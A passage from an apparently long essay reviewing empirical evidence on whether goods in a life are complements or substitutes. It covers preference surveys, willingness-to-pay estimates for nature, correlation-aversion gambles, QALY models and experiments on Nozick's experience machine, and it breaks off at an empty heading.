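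The 2025 survey used finer measurements. Respondents first rated their present level of each aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between changes of 1 to 8 points from those levels. The main estimates come from 574,282 choices by 896 people about 126 aspects. For parents, a point of their children's health was worth about 67 points of an average aspect. A point of life satisfaction was worth about two points. Some of this difference may come from a wish to look good. Respondents also rated how embarrassing it would be to want each aspect openly, and these ratings accounted for about 15% of the variation in the weights.

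Even a weight as large as 67 doesn't imply that a life without that good would be nearly worthless, because any smooth rule looks like a weighted sum over small changes, just as a small piece of a curve looks straight. Benjamin and colleagues rely on this in the earlier study. They ask only about small changes from people's present lives, where they think the answers are most reliable, and they assume that complementarities don't matter for changes that small.

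Suppose someone scores 70 on both friendship and pleasure, and the two have equal weight. If friendship rises to 78, the average rises to 74.0 and the geometric mean to 73.9, a difference no survey could detect. But if friendship falls to 0, the average is 35 and the geometric mean is 0. The additive and multiplicative rules therefore give nearly the same result for small trades, which reveal people's weights most reliably.

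The surveys also contain few answers from people who lack a good. The 2025 estimates for children's health exclude respondents without children, who have no children's health to trade. When a respondent rated an aspect below 8, the survey offered only increases.

Still, the 2025 data could in principle reveal an elasticity, because they include both levels and weights. According to the formula, someone with half as much of a good as another person, and the same amount of everything else, should value an extra point of it twice as much if the elasticity is 1, and about 1.4 times as much if it is 2. People with lower levels placed more value on a further point for many, but not all, of the 16 aspects the researchers examined.

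How much of a good people have partly reflects their tastes. Someone who cares a lot about fitness exercises more, ends up fitter, and may still value a further point of fitness more than someone less fit does. Benjamin and colleagues describe this as a mixture of supply and demand. People with less of a good value an increase more if they differ from others only in how easily they can get it, but people with more of it value an increase more if the only difference is taste. The slope therefore measures how fast a good's value falls as people get more of it only if tastes are the same, or if researchers follow the same people as their circumstances change.

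### How much people want when it costs nothing

Trades show what people will give up, but not whether they would want more of a good if they had to give up nothing for it. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked 2,392 people in one study and 6,239 in another to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, intelligence and length of life.

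The answers were modest. In a summary for the psychology society SPSP, Matthew Hornsey reports that people typically wanted 70% to 80% of the maximum for happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem. The median ideal IQ was about 130. People wanted to live to 90 on average, and the median ideal lifespan rose only to 120 when they imagined a pill that would keep them young forever.

Taken at face value, these answers don't fit the elasticity formula, because its V rises with every increase in any good. They suggest that people reach a point where more of a good adds nothing or even makes life worse. If that is right, great abundance of some goods can't make up for the absence of another, even if the goods aren't complements. Suppose five goods can each add at most 20 points to a life. A life with plenty of four and none of the fifth has 80 points out of 100, and more of the four won't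 raise that total.

It isn't clear that people are sated at 75%, though. Someone who reads "100% pleasure" may picture a life with nothing else in it, and choose 75% to leave room for work or grief. Hornsey himself thinks people want a blend of light and dark experiences. Perhaps happiness means more to people who have known sadness, in which case people see a good and an evil as complements. Or they may think very high self-esteem makes a person unbearable, which is an objection to its effects.

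People's ideals also vary by culture. Hornsey and colleagues found more modest ideals in what they call holistic cultures, which emphasise contradiction and change, although the cultures did not differ in their ideals for society. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, reanalysed data on ideal life satisfaction from 61 countries and concluded that aiming for the maximum is mostly characteristic of rich Western democracies.

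### What people pay for nature as they get richer

Environmental economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between goods people produce and buy and goods nature provides, such as clean air, scenery and wildlife. It measures how well the produced goods can replace the natural ones. If cars and phones are good substitutes for forests, economic growth can compensate people for losing forests. The most comprehensive estimate comes from *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2024).

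They never observe anyone swapping a forest for a car. Instead they infer the elasticity from how much more richer people say they would pay for an environmental improvement:

1. They collected 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 studies in 74 countries. In each study, researchers had asked people how much they would pay for some improvement in nature. The average was $164 a year.
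2. They estimated how willingness to pay rises with income, allowing for differences in method, country and type of service. A 1% higher income went with a 0.59% higher willingness to pay, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.72. A person with twice the income would pay about 50% more.
3. They assumed that people value bought goods C and natural goods E according to the elasticity formula. The amount of C that someone would give up for a little more E is then proportional to (C/E)^(1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution.
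4. If everyone has the same E, a 1% rise in C therefore raises willingness to pay by 1/σ percent. So 1/σ is 0.59, and σ is about 1.70, with a range from 1.38 to 2.22.

If bought goods replaced nature perfectly, rich and poor people would offer the same number of dollars for a forest. If value were instead the product of the two, someone twice as rich would offer twice as much. People seem to fall somewhere in between, so bought goods and nature are imperfect substitutes.

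If two goods have equal weight and an elasticity of 1.70, losing one entirely leaves about 18% of the value, with a range of 8% to 28% across the confidence interval. This would be a severe loss, though not the loss of almost everything. The equal weights are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. If natural goods have a weight of 0.1, a world without any keeps about 77% of its value.

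Several of the assumptions are doubtful. For example, richer people may live in greener places, so they already have more E and will offer less for a further improvement. This would make nature look easier to replace than it is. The estimate also varies with the statistical model. When Drupp and colleagues dropped most of their controls, the figure of 0.59 fell to 0.38, which implies an elasticity of 2.6. Among the quarter of observations with the highest incomes, it was 1.91, which implies an elasticity of only 0.52. At that elasticity, the absence of nature would destroy all value. This group may be especially relevant because people in a flourishing future would presumably be rich. However, the figure for the top quarter is very imprecise, and the richer and poorer halves of the data gave nearly the same result (0.71 and 0.68).

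The larger problem is again that the evidence comes from conditions far from severe scarcity. Most of the studies asked about local projects, and where a study offered improvements of several sizes, Drupp and colleagues used the smallest. They acknowledge that people may need some minimum amount of nature. In the version of their model that includes this minimum, value depends on how much nature there is above it. If there is twice as much nature as people need, losing 1% of it removes 2% of the surplus. If there is only 10% more than they need, losing 1% removes 11% of the surplus. An elasticity of 1.70 measured when nature is plentiful is therefore compatible with a total collapse in value as nature approaches the minimum.

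Nature is also partly a cause of other goods. People may pay for cleaner water to stay healthy. In that case, the estimate measures how well money and clean water substitute for each other in producing health, and is little evidence about whether anything could replace the beauty of a river.

### Choices follow attention

All these studies assume that if people respond more to one good than to another, they value it more. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) tested this assumption with goods whose true value he knew. Participants repeatedly chose between a sum of money with a lottery ticket attached and a bundle of three coins and three coloured boxes. The experimenter converted everything in the bundle to cash and added it up, so the items were perfect substitutes. A fully attentive participant would have responded equally to a dollar's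 change in any of them.

Participants responded most to one attribute, and 25% to 89% less to changes of equal value in the others. Most of them could say correctly what each attribute was worth, so not knowing the values didn't cause the gap.

Conlon then told some participants the value of one attribute and that he had picked the attribute at random. Although most already knew the value, participants' response to that attribute rose by 69%, while their response to the others fell by about 10%. In another part of the experiment, participants thought on average that they had a 27% chance of winning the lottery, when the true chance was close to 10%. Telling them the true chance still made them more likely to choose the option with the lottery, because it reminded them of the lottery, which they had been partly ignoring. Conlon concludes that people who overlook an attribute treat it as if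 it were worth nothing.

Asking about a life without friendship also draws people's attention to friendship. They may value it highly partly because the researcher has just mentioned it, and may neglect the pleasure and knowledge that the life still contains. When there is a lot to consider, people may instead overlook a missing good. Some of the women who spent nothing on talents for their ideal partner may not have been thinking about talents, in which case their spending is weaker evidence against a product rule than it seems.

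Conlon's remedy is to draw different participants' attention to different attributes and compare how strongly each group responds to the attribute it was shown. In his experiment, people appeared to value boxes at 31% of the value of coins when they were given information only about a coin, and at 147% when they were given information only about a box. The balanced comparison came within 11% of the true value. A study of missing goods could do the same by reminding half the participants of what a life lacks and the other half of what it has.

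### Wanting the missing good without any complementarity

Even a fully attentive person who strongly prefers the missing good need not see the goods as complements. Take someone with 100 units of pleasure, x, and no knowledge, y. They can have one unit of knowledge or some additional pleasure. Four rules for the value of a life give these results:

| Value of the life | Extra pleasure worth as much as one unit of knowledge | Value left without knowledge, compared with 100 units of each |
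|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | 21 units | 50% |
| (√x + √y)²/4 | 21 units | 25% |
| x/(x + 1) + y/(y + 1) | no amount is enough | 50% |
| √(xy) | no amount is enough | 0% |

Under the rule √x + √y, the life starts with a value of 10. Adding one unit of knowledge would raise it to 11, and so would raising pleasure from 100 to 121. The person would therefore turn down 20 units of pleasure for one unit of knowledge. This preference comes entirely from diminishing returns, because the goods don't interact under this rule.

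The rule x/(x + 1) + y/(y + 1) is more troublesome, because if people might be following it, even their refusal to accept any amount of pleasure in place of knowledge proves little about whether they multiply the goods. Under this rule, each good can add at most 1 to the value of a life, and 100 units of pleasure already add 0.99. Another billion units would add less than 0.01, while the first unit of knowledge adds 0.5. Someone following the rule would therefore choose the knowledge every time, just as someone who multiplies the goods would, but would still think a life without knowledge is half as good as one with plenty of both. If Hornsey's respondents are right that people can have enough of a good thing, many real refusals could be of this kind.

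To tell this person from someone who multiplies, researchers can use a case that starts with little pleasure instead of a lot. With no knowledge, going from one unit of pleasure to two raises the value from 0.5 to 0.67 under this person's rule but leaves it at 0 under √(xy).

The same ambiguity affects the estimates for nature. Suppose the value of a life is C^0.41 + E^0.41, where C is bought goods and E is natural goods, with no interaction between them. Willingness to pay for nature then rises by 0.59% for every 1% rise in income, as Drupp and colleagues found, because an extra dollar means less to someone who already has many. A life with equal amounts of both would keep half its value if it lost nature, compared with 18% under the elasticity formula.

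These two rules put all lives in the same order, as do the two with 21 in the table, so choices between lives that involve no uncertainty cannot show which figure is right.

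## Gambles over health, money and other goods

Gambles can separate rules that put all certain lives in the same order. Suppose someone must choose between two gambles, each settled by the toss of a coin. In the first, heads makes them healthy and rich, and tails makes them ill and poor. In the second, heads makes them healthy and poor, and tails makes them ill and rich. Score health and wealth 1 when they are bad and 2 when they are good. Three rules that rank lives identically then give the gambles these average values:

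| Value of a life | Healthy and rich, or ill and poor | Healthy and poor, or ill and rich |
|---|---|---|
| health × wealth | (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 | (2 + 2)/2 = 2 |
| log₂ health + log₂ wealth | (2 + 0)/2 = 1 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| −1/(health × wealth) | (−0.25 − 1)/2 = −0.625 | (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5 |

Someone who maximizes expected utility picks the gamble with the higher average utility. They take the first gamble under the top rule and the second under the bottom rule, and are indifferent under the middle one. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth and differ only in how they pair the two, so the choice doesn't depend on how much the person wants either one.

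The same reasoning works for any numbers. The person prefers the first gamble if

U(healthy, rich) + U(ill, poor) > U(healthy, poor) + U(ill, rich),

which we can rearrange as

U(healthy, rich) − U(healthy, poor) > U(ill, rich) − U(ill, poor).

The left side is how much wealth adds to a healthy person's life, and the right side is how much it adds to a sick person's. People who prefer the first gamble therefore treat health and wealth as complements, and people who prefer the second treat them as substitutes.

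Scott Richard brought this test into economics in 1975. Economists now call a preference for the second gamble correlation aversion, and the opposite preference correlation seeking. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006), in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, extended the idea to more complicated gambles and took no side on which preference is reasonable. Money might be less valuable to someone too ill to enjoy it, or more valuable because it can make an illness easier to live with.

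A choice between coin tosses shows only the direction of the interaction, not its strength. Let the healthy, rich life be worth 1 and the ill, poor life 0. A person then prefers the first gamble whenever the two mixed lives are worth less than 1 in total, whether each is worth 0.45 or 0.001. The fragility thesis requires something like 0.001. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to offer a choice between a mixed life for certain and a gamble with chance p of both goods and otherwise neither, then vary p until the person is indifferent. The mixed life is then worth p, as on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, which uses gambles against extinction.

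### More money or more years

In *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain* (Attema, l'Haridon and van de Kuilen, 2019), 98 students in Rotterdam imagined having €240,000 and 40 more years to live. They chose between a coin toss that gave them either extra money or extra years and one that gave them both or neither. In a second set of questions, they stood to lose money and years instead. The students earned course credit, and all the outcomes were hypothetical.

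| Change in wealth | Change in years | Share who preferred one change for certain to both or neither |
|---|---|---|
| +€20,000 | +9 | 74% |
| +€44,000 | +7 | 76% |
| +€32,000 | +5 | 81% |
| −€30,000 | −1 | 30% |
| −€6,000 | −3 | 36% |
| −€18,000 | −5 | 32% |

About 79% of the students were correlation averse in most of their choices about gains, but only 29% in most of their choices about losses. Attema and colleagues conclude that people see money and years as substitutes when gaining them but not when losing them.

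The same life, with €240,000 and 40 years, is the worst outcome in the questions about gains and the best in the questions about losses. An expected-utility maximizer could reverse their preference at that point, because two goods can be complements at low levels and substitutes at high ones. In an example from Eeckhoudt and colleagues, the utility function is xy − x²y²/2, with both goods scaled between 0 and 1, and the switch happens where xy is one half. But the researchers chose the starting point, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the students' view of money and years changed at exactly €240,000 and 40 years. More likely, the students reacted to the words "gain" and "loss".

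Their attitudes to gambles on a single good also changed, though less. For gains, 91% were risk averse about years and 84% about money, compared with 45% and 49% for losses. People who were risk averse about a single good were also more likely to be correlation averse, so both kinds of question may partly measure caution.

Another reason the answers on gains are surprising is that a fixed sum has to last longer in a longer life. €240,000 spread over 40 years is €6,000 a year, but over 49 years it is only about €4,900. An extra €20,000 should therefore be more useful to someone who has also gained nine years, which would make money and years complements in causation. Yet three quarters of the students chose the gamble that gives either the extra money or the extra years, but not both.

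### Caution about the total

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, used real money and a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. The two goods were money at an earlier date and money at a later date, two weeks to a year apart. Each participant made 40 choices between two gambles, with chances that rose in steps from 10% to 100%. The first gamble paid a large prize at one date and a small prize at the other. The second paid either large prizes at both dates or small prizes at both. In one version, the large prize was 3,850 kroner and the small one was 100.

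They fitted a model with two stages. The first converts each payment into a value, with diminishing returns and a discount for delay, and adds the two values together. The second applies another curve to the total:

U = T^(1 − η)/(1 − η), where T is the discounted sum of the two values.

If η is 0, only the sum of the payments matters, so the person is indifferent to how they are correlated. The estimate was 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.40, so the average Dane was correlation averse. Based on personal characteristics, the model predicts that only about 5% of the sample were neutral or correlation seeking.

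If we ignore the discount for delay, the estimates imply that the average participant would need about a 58% chance of two large prizes, with two small ones otherwise, to give up a guaranteed pair of one large and one small prize. With no correlation aversion, a 50% chance would be enough.

Within each total T, the two payments add up. The correlation aversion comes entirely from the second curve, which describes caution about the total. So a person can have a purely additive view of what makes a life good and still choose as if the goods were substitutes, because they dislike the risk of a bad life overall. Suppose the person's total is 0 for a life with neither good, 1 for a life with one and 2 for a life with both, and they value each life at the square root of its total. Having one good for certain is then worth 1, while a coin toss between both goods and neither is worth about 0.71.

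Caution can also make people who see goods as complements choose as if they didn't. Suppose someone values a life at health times wealth, but evaluates gambles by the logarithm of that value. They will be indifferent between the two coin tosses, as if the goods were independent. If they are even more cautious, they will choose as if the goods were substitutes. Correlation aversion is therefore weak evidence that people see goods as substitutes, but correlation seeking in cautious people is fairly strong evidence that they see them as complements.

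One could reply that the curve over the total is part of how people value lives, so it can't distort some separate fact about "value". Moorhouse and MacAskill, for instance, define value by such gambles. But a gamble measures value only if one accepts it at the right odds, and it isn't obvious that nervousness about a coin toss should affect which odds are right.

Money at two dates is also barely two goods, because someone who wins in January can save the prize until June. The Danish analysis has to assume that participants lacked perfect opportunities to save and borrow. To the extent that they had them, their dislike of two small prizes is ordinary risk aversion about money.

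Other pairs of goods give similar results. Andersen and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Detlof von Winterfeldt in which 18 people chose between gambles on petrol and ground beef. All but two preferred a coin toss that would win them either petrol or beef to one that would win them both or neither. It's hard to see why petrol would be worth less to someone with plenty of beef, so caution about the total winnings seems the natural explanation. Yet von Winterfeldt found that people's aversion to these gambles was unrelated to their risk aversion about either good alone, which casts some doubt on this explanation.

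Ebert and Kuilen (2015), in *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences*, paired a person's own wealth with waiting time in one experiment and with another person's wealth in a second. Later work on health cites these experiments as evidence of correlation aversion. In the second experiment, a dislike of inequality should push people away from the correlation-averse option. That option always leaves one person ahead, whereas the two end up equal if both win or neither does.

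Donors to charity also seem to prefer spreading benefits. Gangadharan, Harrison and Leroux found in 2015 that private donors were correlation averse about access to water and better sanitation in developing countries, but aid agencies tend to promote the two as complements. Donors might doubt that the two work better together, or might want to be sure that their money achieves something.

### Quality and length of life

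One pair of goods gives the opposite result, and by a wide margin. For Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon (2020), in *Multivariate risk preferences in the QALY model*, 121 Rotterdam students faced the same kind of choice over how long they would live and how healthy they would be. About 90% of their choices were correlation seeking, and 96% of the students were correlation seeking in most of their choices. In one question the two coin tosses were:

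- 40 years at 40% of full health, or 20 years at 60%
- 20 years at 40% of full health, or 40 years at 60%

Nearly everyone preferred the second kind, in which the better health comes with the longer life. About 68% of these students were risk averse about quality of life and 79% about length of life, so their answers are better evidence of complements than the earlier results are of substitutes.

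Health economists had predicted this pattern from the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies years of life by the quality of health in those years. The first gamble gives 16 or 12 QALYs, an average of 14, and the second gives 8 or 24, an average of 16. Even someone cautious enough to take the square root of the QALYs would choose the second gamble, because its square roots average 3.86, compared with 3.73 for the first. Someone who took the logarithm would be indifferent, and only someone more cautious than that would prefer the first.

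But this product is a sum over time. If each year at 60% of full health contributes 0.6, then 40 such years contribute 24. Attema and colleagues explain their result in much the same way, saying that people who live longer experience an improvement in their health for longer. A longer life gives people more time to enjoy health, pleasure and friendship, and each is worth more when it lasts, even if people don't think health and friendship are complements.

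The result shows that people can notice duration. The people who rated Jen's life largely ignored it, but they didn't have to compare lives of different lengths directly, as the Rotterdam students did.

Multiplying quality of health by years of life also implies that extra years lower the total when health is bad enough to make each year worse than nothing. In 1982, Sutherland and colleagues reported that people valued time in very poor health negatively beyond some maximum they thought they could endure. A simple product can't fit this finding, because the same quality of health counts as good for a short time and bad for a long one. People also seem less willing to give up years for better health when they have few years left, as McNeil and colleagues found in 1981.

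### The multiplicative utility function

Decision analysts have a general formula for cases like these. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. It applies when a person's preferences among gambles on one good don't depend on the fixed level of the others. Someone who would accept a certain risky operation to improve their sight, for example, should accept it whether or not they can hear well. For two goods, each scored from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, the formula is:

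1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)

Here k₁ is the value of a life with the first good at its best and the second at its worst, and k₂ is the value of the reverse. K is set so that a life with both goods at their best is worth 1. Multiplying out the brackets gives U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂, which is an additive part plus an interaction.

If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.3, a life with both goods at their best is worth 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4, with the last 0.4 coming from having them together. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.7, it is worth 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4, and the goods are substitutes. So economists can call a utility function "multiplicative" even when it makes goods substitutes. If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, K is 0 and the formula reduces to a weighted sum. The coin toss described earlier tests whether k₁ + k₂ is below or above 1. For a life to have no value whenever either good is at its worst, k₁ and k₂ must both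 be 0, and the formula then becomes U = u₁u₂.

Attema and colleagues also tested whether attitudes to gambles on one good depend on the level of another. Students imagined a treatment that would either improve their quality of life or make it slightly worse, with equal chances. They chose its intensity from 0 to 100%. At 0, they would stay at 60% of full health, and at 100% they would end up at either 50% or full health. The average intensity was 64% when they had 20 years to live, 63% with 30 years and 62% with 40. These averages fit the product rule, but they would fit a sum equally well. The test is also noisy, since only 41% of students gave the same answer when asked the same question again.

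The Health Utilities Index, a system that turns a description of someone's health into a single score, uses a multiplicative function fitted to valuations by members of the public. On scales of this kind, full health is worth 1 and death 0. Here is how such a function behaves, with invented round numbers. Suppose

U = 1.2 × (pain factor) × (sight factor) × (mood factor) − 0.2,

where each factor is 1 when there is no problem. Severe pain lowers its factor to 0.5, blindness to 0.6 and severe depression to 0.5.

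| State of health | Value |
|---|---|
| No problems | 1.00 |
| Blindness only | 0.52 |
| Severe pain only | 0.40 |
| Blindness and severe pain | 0.16 |
| Blindness, severe pain and severe depression | −0.02 |

Severe pain lowers the value of an otherwise healthy life by 0.60 and the value of a blind person's life by 0.36. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conjecture about lives with one severe problem requires this interaction, but a person with either problem alone keeps at least 40% of the value of full health. No single loss comes close to destroying all value because none of the factors falls to zero. A life is about as good as no life at all only when it has all three problems.

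A function like this can therefore be a product without supporting the fragility thesis. To support the thesis, at least one factor would need a floor at or near the point where the total is zero. In the example, that point is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, when the other two factors are at 1.

As in the life-satisfaction surveys, the lowest available answer doesn't necessarily mean that a good is absent, since a severely depressed person may still have some pleasures. With three or more goods, the formula also uses the same K for every pair, so if it treats pain and blindness as complements, it has to treat pain and depression as complements too. Testing whether some pairs are complements and others substitutes would require a more flexible formula.

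### What money is worth to people who are ill

Economists have studied health and money more than any other pair, because whether the two are complements or substitutes affects how much people should save and insure. People who expect their health to decline should save more if money is worth more in poor health, and spend more while they are well if it is worth less.

Studies disagree on whether health and money are complements or substitutes. Viscusi and Evans (1990) analysed data on injuries at work and found that money was worth more to people in good health, which makes the two complements. A year later, the same economists looked only at minor injuries and found that money was almost always worth more after the injury, which makes them substitutes. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013) also estimated how the value of consumption changes with health. Attema, l'Haridon and van de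 Kuilen call the evidence mixed and list ten such studies, including this one.

The two findings on injuries may both be right. After a minor injury, money can pay for treatment, taxis and help around the house, which largely undo the harm. Money can't undo most of the harm of a severe injury, and the injury may rule out many of the things the person used to spend money on. If so, health and money are substitutes for small losses of health and complements for large ones. Researchers who study only small losses would then wrongly conclude that the two are substitutes for large losses too, which are the ones that matter to the fragility thesis.

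Direct gambles haven't settled the question. *Multivariate risk attitude for money and quality of life*, a 2020 thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam based on an online questionnaire, reports that people were correlation averse about health and wealth. That agrees with the students' choices about gains in money and years, but caution about the total could explain both. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* estimated the value of health from trades between income and years of life, and concluded that the data ruled out neither a sum nor a product. Its estimates of how quickly the value of extra income falls differed between questions. That could be because the product rule is wrong, because people discount future years, or because the researchers chose the wrong curve for income.

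Even a clear answer would be about cause and effect, because illness changes what money can buy. A rich person who is too ill to travel benefits less from having the money for a plane ticket, but this doesn't show whether seeing the world is worth less in a life without health.

### When people don't maximize expected utility

All these conclusions about complements assume that people weight each outcome by its probability. Inferring how goods combine from a choice between two coin tosses requires a model of this kind. Researchers who run these experiments often describe their measurements as model-free, and they are right in the sense that a choice can be classified as correlation averse without knowing the reason for it.

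Pessimism alone can produce correlation aversion. If the values of two goods add up for someone, a life with one good might be worth 0.5 and a life with both worth 1. If they treat a 50% chance of the better outcome as if it were 40%, a gamble between having both goods and having neither is worth only 0.4 to them. They therefore prefer to have one good for certain, even though the goods don't interact.

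In *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, Rohde and Yu (2022) designed a measurement that can detect some departures of this kind. Under expected utility, the value of a pair of coin tosses changes linearly with the chance that both go well. Someone who dislikes making the tosses more positively correlated must therefore like making them more negatively correlated, to the same degree. If people don't maximize expected utility, the two attitudes can differ, so Rohde and Yu measured them separately for payments at different times. On average, people were correlation averse by both measures. Andersen and colleagues also repeated their analysis with a model that lets people distort probabilities, and their estimate of η rose from 0.32 to 0.47, so distorted probabilities don't account for the Danish result.

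Distortions matter more at long odds, which a test of the fragility thesis would use. Suppose a life without friendship is worth 0.05 to someone, compared with 1 for a life that has everything. If they treat a 1% chance as though it were 5%, they will be indifferent between a life without friendship for certain and a 1% chance of having everything. The researcher will then record a value of 0.01, a fifth of the true value, and overstate how much is lost without friendship.

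Many studies have found that people overweight small probabilities, which would therefore make value seem more fragile than it is. But the Danes, on average, underweighted them. The curve that Andersen and colleagues fitted to their choices gives almost no weight to a 10% chance of the better prize. Someone who followed this curve would want about a 25% chance of having everything before giving up the life worth 0.05, so the researcher would record its value as about 0.25, five times the true figure.

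An error of that size in either direction matters little for judging whether losing a good removes half of all value or a tenth, but a great deal for judging whether 5% remains or 1%. One remedy is to use gambles on money to measure how each person responds to probabilities, then correct their answers about lives. This assumes that people treat a small chance of a wonderful life the same way they treat a small chance of a few thousand kroner.

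## Experiments on the experience machine

The experience machine takes away contact with reality completely, whereas most of the gambles over health and money changed how much of a good someone had without taking it all away.

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines "superduper neuropsychologists" who stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. He asks whether you should plug in for life, with your experiences chosen in advance. A 1989 version adds that people forget having entered, and that friendly beings from another galaxy offer machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay out to help others.

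Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Hedonism is false if contact with reality is worth anything in itself. Yudkowsky's use of the case requires the stronger claim that a life without that contact is worth almost nothing. Researchers designed most of the experiments to test hedonism, so the results bear on fragility only indirectly.

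### How many people refuse

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers reports surveying students in four first-year marketing and philosophy classes in August 2012. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 (84%) preferred to live in reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version in 2018, and 71% of their participants refused to enter the machine.

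Philosophers answer much as students do. In the PhilPapers *Survey Results* for 2020, 77% of the 1,642 philosophers who answered said they would not enter the machine or leaned that way, and 13% said they would. In *Editors' thoughts*, the survey's editors, David Bourget and David Chalmers, say perhaps they should have asked whether entering is rational. They left respondents to fill in the details of the machine.

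People's answers depend a great deal on the details of the scenario. In Weijers's talk *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), 140 Americans recruited online read a version without the tank and the electrodes. In this version, they had already tried the machine, life in it was vastly more enjoyable, and they still seemed to face tough situations and make their own decisions. Asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept a permanent place, compared with 16% of the students who read Nozick's scenario. Part of the difference may be due to the participants rather than the wording.

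Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill, and the share who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive. Lorenzo Buscicchi, who reviews these experiments in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, argues that it therefore poses a different choice, between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation. Someone on the pill still has real friends and a real job. The higher acceptance rate suggests that many people care more about staying in contact with reality than about having feelings that fit it.

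People also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with the value of reality. Weijers classed 34% of the refusals in his 2014 study as imaginative resistance, in which people reject part of the story, such as the assumption that the machine won't break down. Users of the 1974 machine come out every two years, and another 9% of those who refused wrote something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". He attributed a further 10% to an overactive imagination, including refusals from people who found the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

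### Asking people inside whether they want to leave

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking participants to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along. In the wording quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), the operators apologize for having connected the wrong person and offer a choice between going back to real life and staying connected, with the memory of the conversation removed.

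De Brigard varied what awaited people outside the machine. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 students chose to leave. When it meant the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half left and half stayed. Another version said only that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59% stayed.

With 24 people in a group, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. The difference between the prison and Monaco groups is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment can't show whether most people would leave the machine for Monaco. De Brigard also didn't ask his students Nozick's original question. The usual contrast between the 84% who choose reality from outside the machine and the 13% who choose it from inside therefore compares students in different studies, and reality was an average life in one and a prison cell in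 the other.

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates this bias with a study of electricity customers. One group had reliable, expensive service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. When offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group preferred the one they already had, and only 6% wanted what the other group had.

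Weijers adds that people value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. Suppose contact with reality is worth 4 points to someone and the machine's extra pleasure is worth 6, so that entering would be an improvement. If losses count double, entering means losing 8 to gain 6, so the person refuses. If they were already inside, leaving would mean losing 12 to gain 4, so they would stay. They would refuse both moves whenever the extra pleasure is worth between half and twice as much as contact with reality. If the bias is that strong, a refusal to enter shows only that contact with reality is worth more than half as much to the person as the extra pleasure.

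But loss aversion can't explain why people who thought a machine life was worth nothing would stay in one. Even if losses count twice as much as gains, giving up something worthless is no loss, so these people would have no reason to stay when they could be rich in Monaco. The students who stayed either found some value in the simulated life or were reluctant to change anything, however little they had to lose.

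### Family, friends and disbelief

Those students may have been valuing the people they knew. In 2011, Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's participants had to give up all their relationships to leave. In his own version, Smith stressed that participants who left would have to start from scratch in reality. Of his more varied group, 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's similar version.

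Weijers had already answered an objection of this kind. He argued that if people can reasonably prefer familiar friends who turn out to be simulated over real strangers, then how life feels matters more to them than whether it is real, as a hedonist would expect. That seems right about hedonism as a rival to Nozick's view, although loyalty to particular people isn't the same as a desire for pleasure.

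He later tested the importance of relationships directly. A second group of 101 people read the same story as the 140 Americans, except that all their family and friends had already moved into machines and would be out of reach whether or not they entered one. Acceptance rose from 42% to 68%. Much of the apparent concern for reality therefore seems to be concern for the people in it. Someone who enters the machine loses real friends, real achievements and true beliefs together, so we can't tell from a refusal which of these losses mattered, or whether the person would have tolerated losing only one.

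On one slide, Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share of people who chose reality fell from 58% to 32%. But the share of people who choose something doesn't measure how much they value it. If everybody thought reality slightly better than the machine, 100% would choose it, and a small change in the story could reduce that to zero.

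Disbelief is harder to deal with, because telling people that the machine is safe doesn't make them feel that it is. Weijers suggests that readers' intuitions draw on their experience of computers that crash. In a story where they have lived in a machine all along without noticing, the machine has never failed. This could explain some of the difference between people's answers to Nozick's question and De Brigard's without status quo bias. De Brigard now mentions risk aversion alongside status quo bias in his chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

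The philosopher Ben Bramble worries that a machine able to erase the memory of entering it might replace a person's mind with somebody else's. Anyone who believes this will refuse to enter for the same reason they would refuse to die, whatever they think about the value of reality.

### Advising a stranger

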